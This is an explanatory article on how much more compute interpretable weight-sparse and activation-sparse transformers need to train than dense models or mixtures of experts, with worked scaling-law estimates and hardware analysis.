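# What interpretable sparse architectures cost to train, compared with dense models

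## What is a sparse architecture, and how is its training cost measured?

A sparse architecture is a neural network design that uses only a small part of the network in each computation. In a dense model, by contrast, nearly all weights are nonzero and nearly all are used on every input. Engineers mostly use sparsity to save computation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what a trained network computes from its internal parts, hope that people can understand a network in which few parts are active at once or few parts connect to each other. Whether such a network costs more to train than a dense one depends on the kind of sparsity and on what counts as cost.

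### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token, it carries a list of numbers called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared communication channel that each component reads from and adds its result to. Each position in the list is also called a channel.

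Two kinds of component do the reading and writing. Attention moves information between tokens, by comparing the current token with earlier ones and copying over a weighted mix of what they hold. The MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. In its classic form it computes

W₂ · σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the residual stream at one token, W₁ and W₂ are matrices, b₁ and b₂ are small offsets, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. One row of W₁ and the matching column of W₂ make up a neuron. The row fixes which pattern in the residual stream switches the neuron on, and the column fixes what the neuron then adds to the stream.

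The entries of the matrices are weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. A neuron's activation is its output on a particular token, so it changes from token to token. Much confusion about sparsity comes from mixing up weights and activations.

### One small layer, made sparse in three ways

An MLP layer with four channels and eight neurons has 8 × 4 = 32 weights in W₁ and another 32 in W₂, for a total of 64, not counting the offsets.

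Weight sparsity fixes most of the 64 weights at zero. If 16 are nonzero, so that each neuron reads one channel and writes to one channel, the density, or fraction of weights that are nonzero, is 1 in 4. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained much sparser models for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, with densities as low as about 1 in 1,000. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each matrix to zero.

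Activation sparsity keeps all 64 weights but lets only a few neurons, say two of the eight, have a nonzero output on any one token. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) does this with a gate that keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. In the paper's main model, the gate keeps 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer. These eight change from token to token, and the layer has to compute every neuron's input before the gate can select them.

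A mixture of experts (MoE) divides the eight neurons into, say, four experts of two neurons each. A router, which is a separate small matrix, scores the experts and sends each token to one of them. The layer still stores all 64 expert weights, which count as total parameters, but each token uses only 16 of them, which count as active parameters.

| Version of the layer | Nonzero weights | Neurons that can be active on one token | Weights multiplied per token by dense kernels |
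|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 64 | 8 | 64 |
| Weight-sparse | 16 | 8 | 64 |
| Activation-sparse | 64 | 2 | 64 |
| MoE | 64, plus 16 in the router | 2 | 16, plus 16 in the router |

A kernel is a routine that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), and a dense kernel multiplies every entry of the matrix it receives, including zeros. The router takes up a large share of the computation here only because the layer is tiny. With thousands of neurons per expert, that share is close to zero.

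A model can have more than one kind of sparsity. The weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues also have mild activation sparsity, with about 1 in 4 activations nonzero. Gao and colleagues classify MoEs as "weight-dense" because almost all of their weights are nonzero. For MoEs, "sparsity" has two meanings. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) uses it for the share of experts that are inactive for a given token, whereas Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, use it for the share of all parameters that are inactive. The second figure is normally lower because the attention weights are active for every token.

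### Why sparsity should make a network easier to read

Most neurons in language models are hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues' definition also requires that changing the neuron's activation changes the model's behaviour on those concepts. Attention heads have the same problem, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out, so splitting a network into its architectural parts does not produce parts that each do one job.

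The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small networks trained on artificial data. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an even smaller example, with three colours stored in two neurons. The neurons' activations are (1, 0) for red, (−1/2, √3/2) for green and (−1/2, −√3/2) for blue. The first neuron reacts to all three colours and the second to two of them, so neither represents a single colour.

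The network can still recover the colours. It tests for red by multiplying the stored pair by red's pair, entry by entry, and adding the results. Red alone gives 1, while green or blue alone gives −1/2, which a ReLU turns into zero. When red and green occur together, the test for each gives only 1/2, and when all three occur together, every test gives zero. This interference is tolerable only if few concepts are present at a time, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats rare concepts as the natural candidates for overlap.

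Weight sparsity counters this arrangement by removing connections. A neuron with a single incoming weight cannot read a concept spread across four channels, which pushes training toward putting the concept in one channel. Gao and colleagues give this as their rationale. Sparsity also makes the computation easier to trace. A dense neuron that reads from a residual stream of 2,048 channels has 2,048 incoming weights, while one at a density of 1 in 1,000 has only a handful.

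Activation sparsity limits how many neurons are active at once. The layer's output on any token is then the sum of K known columns of W₂, and each neuron has to specialise because few are available at a time. The connections stay dense, so every active neuron still takes input from every channel. There is less reason to expect specialisation in MoEs, since an expert is a block of ordinary neurons with dense weights.

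All of this assumes that superposition is the main cause of polysemanticity, which is unproven for large models. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own. If this is common, adding neurons to a network will not be enough to make them monosemantic.

### Counting training compute

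The standard estimate of training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOPs), is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from three matrix multiplications. Each weight does work once when the model makes its prediction, once when the error signal travels back to earlier layers, and once when the training procedure computes the correction to the weight itself. Each time costs one multiplication and one addition. A dense model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The rule leaves out the token-to-token comparisons inside attention, which grow with the length of the text.

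The choice of N matters more than the approximation. N counts all the parameters in a dense model but only the active ones in an MoE, a convention that Sarkar and colleagues follow. An MoE that stores 4 billion parameters and uses 200 million per token therefore takes a twentieth of the compute needed to train a dense 4-billion-parameter model on the same tokens.

When a weight-sparse model is trained on dense kernels, N counts every position in the weight matrices, including the zeros, because the hardware multiplies those too. Gao and colleagues also kept the gradients and the optimiser's running averages dense, and began each run with a dense model that they thinned out over the first half of training. At a density of 1 in 1,000, counting only the nonzero weights would understate the compute by a factor of up to 1,000. For an activation-sparse model on dense kernels, N likewise includes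 all the parameters. A special kernel could skip the idle neurons' columns in W₂, but the forward pass in the small layer above would still need all 32 weights in W₁ and 8 in W₂, or 40 of the 64.

### The compute multiplier, and what to hold equal

The compute multiplier is the training compute that a sparse design needs to reach a given loss, divided by what a dense model needs to reach the same loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, in nats per token. A multiplier above 1 means the sparse design needs more compute. Gao and colleagues put it at 100 to 1,000 for their weight-sparse models, while MoEs usually come out below 1 when compute is counted in FLOPs. The multiplier can vary with the loss chosen, and a poorly tuned dense baseline will make it too low.

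Few papers report the multiplier directly. Most hold some other quantity equal and compare the models on what remains, and the choice of quantity can determine which model does better. Sarkar and colleagues fitted a scaling law to their MoE runs that predicts loss from total parameters, sparsity, training tokens and the fineness of the experts. The table uses this law to show the effect of that choice, comparing a model with 50% of its parameters idle on each token to one with 95% idle. In both models, the experts are a quarter as wide as the dense layer they replace. In every comparison, the 50% model has 4 billion total parameters, 2 billion of them active, and trains on 20 billion tokens, for a predicted loss of 2.00.

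| Held equal | The 95% model | Result for the 95% model |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters and tokens | 4 billion total, 0.2 billion active, 20 billion tokens | Loss 2.09: worse |
| Total parameters and compute | The same model, 200 billion tokens | Loss 1.84: better |
| Total parameters and loss | The same model, about 39 billion tokens | About a fifth of the compute, nearly twice the tokens |
| Active parameters, tokens and compute | 40 billion total, 2 billion active, 20 billion tokens | Loss 1.90: better, with ten times the memory for weights |

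These figures are predictions from a fitted curve, not results from training runs, and the entry at 200 billion tokens is probably the least reliable. The first three rows concern the same two models. Someone short of training text would choose the 50% model, while someone short of compute would choose the other.

Wall-clock time can change the order again, because the time per FLOP differs between designs. MoEs take extra time to send tokens between GPUs and run many small multiplications. For a cluster of 512 GPUs, Sarkar and colleagues estimate that the sparsest MoE in their comparison, which has the lowest loss for a fixed number of FLOPs, takes 1.70 times as long per FLOP as the least sparse one. For 32 GPUs running for five days, they predict that an intermediate sparsity gives the lowest loss, 0.031 nats below the sparsest design. They then trained a selection of the models and found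 that the order by loss reversed when they measured training in hardware time instead of FLOPs.

Interpretability papers tend to compare models at equal loss, since a model that predicts badly may have simple internals only because it does less. Gao and colleagues compare the circuits of sparse and dense models at similar loss. Korznikov and colleagues also match on loss, and they trained all 35 of their models on the same tokens. Their main sparse model reached the same loss as a dense model whose MLP layers are an eighth as wide, but its greater width meant that training it on dense kernels took considerably more compute.

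### What a small loss gap is worth in compute

When a paper reports the losses of a sparse and a dense model at equal compute, the gap can be converted into a compute multiplier. Part of the loss is irreducible, because no model could predict text perfectly. Suppose the rest, the reducible loss, falls for dense models as compute to the power −a. If a sparse model trained with compute C has a reducible loss 5% higher than a dense model trained with the same C, a dense model could have reached the sparse model's loss with compute C/1.05^(1/a). The multiplier at that loss is therefore 1.05^(1/a).

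Because the exponent a is small, its inverse is large, so a 5% gap gives a compute multiplier of 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7, when a = 0.05, and about 1.4 when a = 0.15. Both values are assumptions chosen to show the range. The law of Sarkar and colleagues has exponents of 0.105 for parameters and 0.207 for tokens. With only those two terms, and compute divided optimally between them, the combined exponent is 0.105 × 0.207 / (0.105 + 0.207), or about 0.07, and a 5% gap means roughly twice the compute.

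The 5% refers to reducible loss, whereas papers normally report total loss. Suppose a dense model has a total loss of 2.00, of which 0.50 is irreducible (about what Sarkar and colleagues estimate for the dense limit on their data). A sparse model at 2.10 is 5% worse in total loss but 6.7% worse in reducible loss, which raises the multiplier from 2.7 to 3.6 at a = 0.05. The irreducible part is estimated from a curve fit, so any multiplier calculated this way is rough. Two models that a paper describes as having similar loss may still differ by a factor of two or three in training compute.

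## How much more compute do weight-sparse transformers need?

The estimate that weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of dense models comes from one set of experiments, which Gao and colleagues ran at OpenAI and published in November 2025. They used small models trained on Python code. How far the estimate applies to other models depends on what the team trained, how they trained it and how they measured interpretability.

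### The models and their training data

The models follow the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels, and they process at most 256 tokens at a time. In GPT-2's usual proportions, a network of this size has roughly 400 million weights, so a density of 1 in 1,000 leaves about 400,000 of them nonzero. The limit also covers the offsets and the token embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that first represent each token in the residual stream, so the team could widen a model while holding its number of nonzero weights constant.

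The training text is Python code generated with GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base. About 10 billion tokens consist of simple, repetitive idioms, and another 25 billion are closer to ordinary Python. The simple part was meant to bring out interesting circuits in small models, and some of the smaller experiments used only that part. The vocabulary has only 2,048 tokens.

Several design choices favour readability over speed. The attention heads are only 16 channels wide, which makes them slower on a GPU, but the team's informal impression is that it also makes them closer to monosemantic. The models also have one dense component, a table that adjusts the prediction using only the most recent token, so the sparse weights don't have to memorise which token usually follows which. With this vocabulary the table has about 4.2 million entries, several times the number of nonzero weights in the sparsest models.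 Gao and colleagues accept it because its meaning is simple.

### The training step

Each training step starts as it would for a dense model, with AdamW, a standard optimiser for transformers, updating every weight, including those at zero. The procedure then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero, leaving the same fraction nonzero in every matrix.

For example, suppose a matrix has four weights, of which two may be nonzero. Before a training step, the weights are 0.90, −0.50, 0 and 0. The optimiser changes them to 0.88, −0.30, 0.35 and 0.05. The procedure keeps 0.88 and 0.35, so the third connection replaces the second. Any connection can return this way, but it has to overtake the weakest surviving weight in a single update, because the procedure resets it to zero whenever it falls short.

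The limit on nonzero weights tightens linearly over the first half of training, taking the model from dense to sparse. For the largest and sparsest models, the team extended this phase to 80% of training. Sparser models also need larger updates, so the team divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by the square root of the number of nonzero weights. Going from a fully dense model to one with 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero, this correction alone raises the learning rate about 32-fold. Without it, gradual tightening brought no benefit.

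Many neurons still ended up dead, contributing nothing to the output. To limit this, the procedure leaves every neuron and attention channel at least four nonzero weights. This rule raised the loss, and Gao and colleagues are unsure whether they would use it again. They found a programming error that made the embeddings and offsets sparse over a few steps in the middle of training, but left it in because fixing it made the models very slightly worse. They also tried an older technique by Louizos and others, which learns the zeros through a smooth penalty on the number of nonzero weights, and it gave slightly higher loss at every sparsity tested.

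### Measuring interpretability by circuit size

The team wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. In one, it has to decide whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark, and in another, whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, the team searched for the smallest circuit that still performs it.

A circuit here consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a component reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to one forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

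To find a circuit, the pruning procedure gives every node a switch and trains the switches with the model's weights frozen. The training objective is the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes left on. Because a switch is either on or off, it has no useful gradient, so the procedure uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. Nodes that are off output their average activation over the training text rather than zero, so they contribute nothing specific to the particular example.

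A model is scored by finding, for each of the 20 tasks, the smallest circuit that reaches a target loss, and taking the geometric mean of the circuits' edge counts. The standard target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right answer. The search itself takes a lot of compute, because the team ran 256 pruning jobs for each model and task to find good settings, or 5,120 for a model scored on all 20 tasks.

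For their main comparison, Gao and colleagues took a sparse and a dense model with the same pretraining loss and varied the target task loss. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges. Part of this gap comes from how edges are counted. The switches remove nodes, not individual edges, so if ten channels feed ten neurons in a dense model, the circuit has 100 edges even when most of those weights hardly matter. Gao and colleagues say that pruning edges directly would be ideal. This would probably shrink the dense circuits more than the sparse ones.

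They also ran the reverse test, removing only the circuit from the sparse model, and performance on the task collapsed. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program replicated the main results but doubted that the circuits reflect the model's true computations.

### A circuit that closes strings

The clearest example is the circuit for quotation marks, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, so the model must carry the type of mark from the start of the string to its end.

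Two neurons in the first MLP layer first process the opening quotation mark. Their output produces one residual channel that is positive for either kind of mark, which indicates that a quotation mark is present, and a second that indicates the kind by being positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

An attention head in layer 10 carries out the remaining steps (this model is deeper than most of the others). The head compares a number from the current token, called the query, with a key from each earlier token, and copies a value from the tokens it attends to. The key comes from the channel that registers any quotation mark, and the value comes from the channel that registers which kind it is. The query is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark wherever the string ends. It copies a positive or negative number to the last token, and the sign determines which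 closing mark the model predicts.

The four central components (two neurons, one query-key channel and one value channel) have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Because there are so few connections, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find the circuit by inspecting the weights, without knowing the task in advance. They spent about one researcher-day each on this circuit and two others, which they chose because they looked simple.

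A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding tokens, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. The average falls as the text gets longer, so two opening brackets give 0.1 among 20 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. The team therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists wrongly, and the unpruned model did. Dense models of similar capability could be made to fail in the same way. This circuit is harder to isolate, since its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network and components left out of the simplified description have another 1,217.

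### The capability-interpretability frontier

A single pair of models cannot show how the tradeoff involved in getting small circuits changes with scale. The team therefore trained models with five numbers of nonzero weights, from 0.9 million to 14.8 million, and with about 10 million to 1 billion total parameters. Pretraining loss ranged from roughly 0.9 to 1.3 nats per token, and average circuit size from about 500 to 4,000 edges. The table lists the effects of three changes. The last column is calculated with the 6 × N × D rule, counting zero weights in N.

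| Change | Pretraining loss | Circuits | Training compute on dense kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total | Higher | Smaller | Unchanged |
| More total parameters, same number of nonzero weights | Lower | Smaller | Rises in proportion to the total |
| More training tokens | Lower | Generally larger | Rises in proportion to the tokens |

Reducing the number of nonzero weights makes a model's circuits simpler but the model less capable. Widening the model improves this tradeoff but requires more compute. A model with 1 billion parameters, 0.9 million of them nonzero, takes ten times as many multiplications per token as one with 100 million parameters and the same number of nonzero ones.

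Widening a network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed helps because there are more possible places to put the connections. Recording which 0.9 million positions out of 100 million are nonzero takes about 8 bits per nonzero weight. With 1 billion positions, it takes between 11 and 12 bits, so the pattern of connections can hold more information. The connections are also spread over more neurons and channels, so each neuron or channel has fewer connections and is easier to interpret.

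Getting both lower loss and small circuits from a sparse model requires spending extra compute on width rather than longer training. Dense models can use extra compute to lower loss by adding parameters or training on more tokens. In the sparse models, more tokens also lowered the loss, but the circuits generally grew, and Gao and colleagues found no general improvement in the trade-off between loss and circuit size at the training lengths they used.

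Mild activation sparsity improved the tradeoff between loss and circuit size. Much greater activation sparsity, with the numbers of total and nonzero weights held constant, produced models with a worse tradeoff than others.

The frontier also depends on circuit size being a good measure of interpretability. As a second measure, the team replaced each node in a circuit with a switch that has only two output values and checked how much the task loss rose. A node that can be replaced this way with little rise in loss is easier to explain, because the explanation only has to cover when the node is on. Wider models with the same number of nonzero weights generally did better on this test too, although the results were noisy. But models with fewer nonzero weights generally did worse, the opposite of the result for circuit size. So the sparsest models have the smallest circuits, but the nodes in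 them are more likely to carry information in how strongly they activate.

### Where the estimate of 100 to 1,000 comes from

Gao and colleagues give the range in a list of limitations. It covers both training and inference, relative to dense models of "comparable capability". They do not say which models fall at which end of the range.

Training a sparse model with 1 billion total parameters once on all 35 billion tokens would take about 2 × 10²⁰ operations on dense kernels. By the estimate, a dense model could reach the same loss with between 2 × 10¹⁷ and 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the dense model also trained on 35 billion tokens, it would have between 1 million and 10 million parameters. The sparse models in the frontier experiment have between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights, so this range is about what one would expect if a nonzero weight in a sparse model were roughly as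 useful as a weight in a dense model and the multiplications by zero contributed almost nothing. This is only a rough plausibility check, because a dense model would not necessarily train on the same number of tokens.

Sparse and dense models with equal loss seem to have comparable capability in this case. Gao and colleagues found that the losses of sparse and dense models on individual tokens are strongly correlated, about as strongly as those of two dense models that started from different random weights, so largely the same tokens are hard for both kinds of model.

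The team has not published a curve showing how the multiplier changes with loss, density or model size. To draw one, someone would have to train a series of dense models on the same code, fit their loss against compute, and read off the compute at which the dense models match each sparse one. The existing plots are a poor substitute, because the team changed settings between experiments and warns that numbers in different plots are difficult to compare. Without such a curve, nobody can tell whether the multiplier grows or shrinks as the models get larger. The published range of 100 to 1,000 is compatible with both, though a multiplier that grows with scale would be a far worse prospect.

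One member of the team later called the range "quite pessimistic" in the comments on *Why not just train for interpretability*, a LessWrong post that argues against designing interpretable architectures by guesswork. The team member was replying to a commenter who had cited the figure as evidence that useful levels of sparsity cripple a model. The reply explained that the group had concentrated on making the method work at all and had not tried very hard to make it efficient. It therefore seemed possible to narrow the gap a lot, but not to match the best training methods.

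The comment includes no new measurement, but the paper partly supports it. Dead neurons waste computation, and Gao and colleagues believe their procedure searches inefficiently for the best set of connections to keep. Better methods could reduce both problems. They also expect a lasting hardware disadvantage, because GPUs process scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. The range of 100 to 1,000 is therefore best read as describing one early implementation, and the lowest multiplier that weight sparsity could reach is unknown.

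### The limit on size

A developer willing to use the extra compute still could not simply train a larger interpretable model. Gao and colleagues state that scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while preserving interpretability remains a challenge. The largest nonzero parameter count in their frontier experiment is 14.8 million.

In a post announcing the paper, Gao and colleagues say it is unlikely that anyone will ever train frontier models directly with this method. Their main goal is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, for example at the level of GPT-3. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, nearly 12,000 times the number of nonzero weights in the largest of these sparse networks. The team member who commented on LessWrong said that being 100 times behind in compute is about one generation of GPT models, and argued that an interpretable model that far behind the frontier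 would still be very valuable for a theory of intelligence. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI proposes two ways around the inefficiency: extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models, and developing more efficient methods of training for interpretability.

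## Why does weight sparsity cost so much?

When a weight-sparse transformer with 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero runs on dense kernels, 99.9% of its weight multiplications are by zero. Better hardware or software could remove some of this wasted computation. But on any hardware, it is hard to find a good set of connections during training, and a network with few nonzero weights can store less than a dense network of the same width.

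### Why GPUs multiply the zeros

The Tensor Cores in an Nvidia H100, a GPU that many developers use for training, multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, at up to about 989 trillion operations per second in half precision. The rest of the chip, mainly the general-purpose CUDA cores, performs about 60 trillion. A fast matrix multiplication copies rectangular tiles of both matrices from main memory into a small memory next to the arithmetic units, multiplies them on the Tensor Cores in blocks of up to 128 by 256, and writes back the result. This is efficient because each copied number is used in many multiplications.

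Gao and colleagues keep the largest weights wherever they fall, which is called unstructured sparsity. At a density of 1 in 1,000, about 33 of the 32,768 weights in a 128 by 256 block are nonzero. The GPU can move and multiply the whole block, or it can fetch the 33 weights one by one, which rules out bulk copying and usually the Tensor Cores. *cuTeSpMM* (2025), however, presents a Tensor Core kernel for matrices that are well over 99% sparse. It reports large speedups over an earlier sparse kernel, though that is easier to beat than dense multiplication.

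Nvidia GPUs since the A100 can also skip zeros in one regular pattern, called 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero. In theory, this speeds up computation by at most a factor of two, however many weights are zero. Gao and colleagues generally gained less when they tried it. In *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond*, Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues (2026) combined the pattern with structured activation sparsity and trained language models 1.4 to 1.7 times faster, with no loss of quality on their benchmarks. But a neuron that reads from 2,048 channels can still have 1,024 nonzero incoming weights under this pattern, far too many to trace by hand. Their method also returns to dense training steps towards the end.

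### What a training step could gain

At a density of 1 in 1,000, a perfect sparse kernel for the CUDA cores would do a thousandth of the dense kernel's multiplications at about a sixteenth of the rate. It would therefore finish about 61 times faster (1,000 × 60/989).

Only two of the three matrix multiplications in a training step use the weight matrix. The third computes the weight gradient, or the correction to each weight, by multiplying activations by error signals, and both of those are dense, or nearly so. If each multiplication takes one unit of time on Tensor Cores, the sparse kernel shortens the step from 3 units to

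1/61 + 1/61 + 1 ≈ 1.03

which is a gain of about 2.9 times. Even an infinitely fast sparse kernel would gain only a factor of 3.

Training uses only the gradient entries for the weights it keeps, but it chooses those weights after the update, so it has to compute the gradient for every weight first. The optimiser's running averages are just as hard to make sparse. When Gao and colleagues kept only the most important ones, training suffered.

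Real sparse kernels are also slower than the speeds above imply. By those speeds, CUDA cores should overtake Tensor Cores below a density of 60/989, or about 6%, but Gao and colleagues found that they do so only below 1%. If the crossover is at 1%, the sparse kernel is about 10 times faster than the dense one at a density of 1 in 1,000, and the training step is 2.5 times faster. Improving the kernel therefore matters much less than avoiding the dense gradient.

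The gradual change from dense to sparse reduces the gain further. If the density falls linearly to 1 in 1,000 over the first half of training, it averages about 25% over the whole run, so hardware that skipped every zero in all three multiplications would reduce the computation by at most a factor of four. With the idealised CUDA-core kernel and a dense weight gradient, the whole run would be only about 1.5 times faster, because the weights are too dense for the kernel to help during most of the first half. This slowdown may be avoidable, since the team reached similar final loss with schedules that cut the density rapidly over the first few training steps.

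The team did not use sparse kernels to train its models because rebuilding the code around them would have slowed the research. Sparse kernels would help inference more than training, since inference needs only the multiplication that makes the prediction and could in principle benefit from the full factor of 61.

### Finding the right connections

Training a sparse network means choosing which connections to have as well as how strong to make them. In a 2,048 by 8,192 matrix, a density of 1 in 1,000 allows about 17,000 connections among 16.8 million possible positions.

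This search can get stuck when neurons die. The gradient for a neuron's incoming weights passes through its outgoing weights, and the gradient for its outgoing weights is proportional to its activation. If a neuron loses all its weights and its offset, its activation is zero and neither set of weights receives a gradient, so it cannot recover. The minimum of four nonzero weights per neuron guards against this, and Gao and colleagues hope that better ways of restarting dead neurons will make training more efficient.

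Dynamic sparse training (DST), an older line of research on the same search, keeps the network sparse throughout training and periodically replaces some of its connections. SET, from 2018, removes the smallest weights and adds new connections at random. RigL (Evci and others, 2020) adds them where the gradient is largest. RigL therefore needs the full gradient only when it changes the connections, and Gao and colleagues mention this as a possible way to avoid computing it at every step. If one full gradient every 100 steps were enough, and the sparse kernel handled the other computation, the gain in the idealised example would rise from 2.9 times to about 50 times.

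Most experiments with language models stop at around 90% sparsity, so it is unknown whether such methods find good connections at extreme sparsity. Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, found that RigL performed similarly to or worse than gradually removing the smallest weights, and was more sensitive to its settings as models grew. *Dynamic Sparse Training of Diagonally Sparse Networks* (2025) restricts the nonzero weights to diagonals of the matrix, which suits GPUs better. Two sizes of GPT-2 trained this way at 40% to 90% sparsity predicted text better than those trained with competing DST methods, and the gap widened as sparsity increased. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) still describes DST as underexplored for large language models.

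Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive test in *When Data Is Scarce*, with 500 training runs at up to 93.75% sparsity that replaced connections in the same way as SET. With the number of nonzero weights held constant, greater sparsity lowered the loss slightly at first, but the benefit then levelled off or reversed. They report that sparse models at the best sparsity for compute match dense ones with 8 to 10 times fewer training FLOPs, assuming that compute depends only on the nonzero weights. Dense kernels would do 8 times as much computation at 87.5% sparsity and 16 times as much at 93.75%, enough to cancel most or all of a saving of that size.

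### How much a sparse network can hold

Even a perfectly trained sparse network has fewer adjustable numbers than a dense one of the same width. To measure what this costs, Frantar and colleagues trained vision and language models at sparsities of 0, 50, 75 and 87.5%, and fitted the loss with

L = (a_S · (1 − S)^b_S + c_S) · N^(−b_N) + (a_D / D)^b_D + c

where S is the sparsity, N the number of nonzero weights and D the amount of training data. The remaining symbols are fitted constants. For the language models, a_S is 16.8, b_S is 0.722, c_S is 45.0 and b_N is 0.245. The first bracket is therefore 61.8 for a dense network and falls towards 45.0 as sparsity approaches 100%.

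A nonzero weight thus contributes more to performance in a sparse network than in a dense one, presumably because its position also carries information. But a dense network trained on the same data to the same loss needs at most (61.8/45.0)^(1/0.245), or about 3.65, times as many weights as the sparse network has nonzero weights.

The table lists the compute multipliers this law implies, assuming the sparse and dense models train on the same number of tokens. The last column is for imaginary hardware that skips every zero. That column uses the training schedule of Frantar and colleagues, who kept the model dense for the first quarter of training and finished pruning three quarters of the way through.

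| Sparsity | Dense weights needed per nonzero weight | Multiplier on dense kernels | Multiplier with every zero skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.59 | 1.3 | 0.87 |
| 75% | 2.16 | 1.9 | 0.98 |
| 87.5% | 2.63 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 99% (extrapolated) | 3.5 | 29 | 11 |
| 99.9% (extrapolated) | 3.6 | 280 | 100 |

The last column stays high at extreme sparsity because the network starts with far more nonzero weights than it ends with. A network that ends training with 1 million nonzero weights starts with 1 billion, and the dense phase uses most of the training compute.

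Moderate sparsity can still be worthwhile if the number of nonzero weights is fixed, for example to limit inference compute. Frantar and colleagues estimate that, for language models on dense kernels, 50% sparsity becomes the best use of a given amount of training compute when training lasts about 70 times as long as is compute-optimal for a dense model. If the hardware could skip every zero, less than three times as long would be enough. Sparsity patterns that GPUs handle well provide less capacity. With one nonzero weight in every four, each nonzero weight was worth only 1.62 dense weights, compared with 2.16 for unstructured sparsity at the same density.

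### Is the estimate just the inverse of the density?

On dense kernels, the compute multiplier would equal the inverse of the density if each nonzero weight were worth exactly one dense weight and both models trained on the same tokens. It would then be 100 at a density of 1 in 100 and 1,000 at 1 in 1,000, which happens to match the published range of 100 to 1,000. Under the law of Frantar and colleagues, each nonzero weight is worth more than one dense weight, which lowers the multiplier to about 280 at 1 in 1,000 and to 29, below the published range, at 1 in 100. If the true multiplier at 1 in 1,000 is closer to 1,000, poor optimisation must be cancelling the extra value of each nonzero weight. Multiplying by zero therefore accounts for most of the estimate, but the multiplier is not exactly the inverse of the density.

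These multipliers are probably too low because they assume that the sparse and dense models train on the same number of tokens. A dense model with a few million weights gains little from the later part of a 35-billion-token training run. A somewhat larger dense model trained on fewer tokens could reach the same loss with less compute.

A newer scaling law gives a very different answer. Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, propose that the loss depends on the average number of nonzero weights during training, N̄, instead of the final number:

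L = A / N̄^α + B / D^β + E

Jin and colleagues fitted this law to 30 runs with final sparsities of 0 to 80%, in models that started with 58 million to 468 million parameters. At 80% sparsity, the average parameter count over training was about 40% of the starting count, so the finished model matched a dense one with twice as many weights as it had left. The law of Frantar and colleagues gives a similar ratio, 2.3, at the same sparsity. Neither group's sparsity made training faster in practice. Jin and colleagues note that their real compute could be up to five times the figure they report, because their software sets weights to zero but still computes with them.

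At the sparsity that Gao and colleagues use, the two laws make very different predictions. A model with 1 billion parameters that is thinned out linearly to 1 million nonzero weights over the first half of training averages about 250 million nonzero weights over the whole run. By the law of Jin and colleagues, it should perform like a dense model with 250 million parameters, a multiplier of only 4. By the law of Frantar and colleagues, it should perform like a dense model with 3.6 million, a multiplier of about 280, which fits the estimate of 100 to 1,000 far better. The law of Jin and colleagues probably gives too low a multiplier here because 1 million weights cannot hold everything the model learned with 250 million. Jin and colleagues claim only that quality survives up to a certain degree of compression.

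Wu and colleagues extended the fitted range to 93.75% sparsity, for models that see the same text several times. In their law, the term for model size contains the factor

(1 − S)^ε + P · S^μ

The second part lowers the loss as sparsity increases, because P is negative. The first part grows near 100% sparsity, because ε is slightly below zero, so beyond some point more sparsity raises the loss. Repeated text is also more useful to sparse models. Under the law, a text repeated without limit is worth at most 5.4 times its length to a dense model and 7.9 times to one at 50% sparsity. A developer with little text but plenty of compute might therefore prefer some sparsity even on ordinary hardware.

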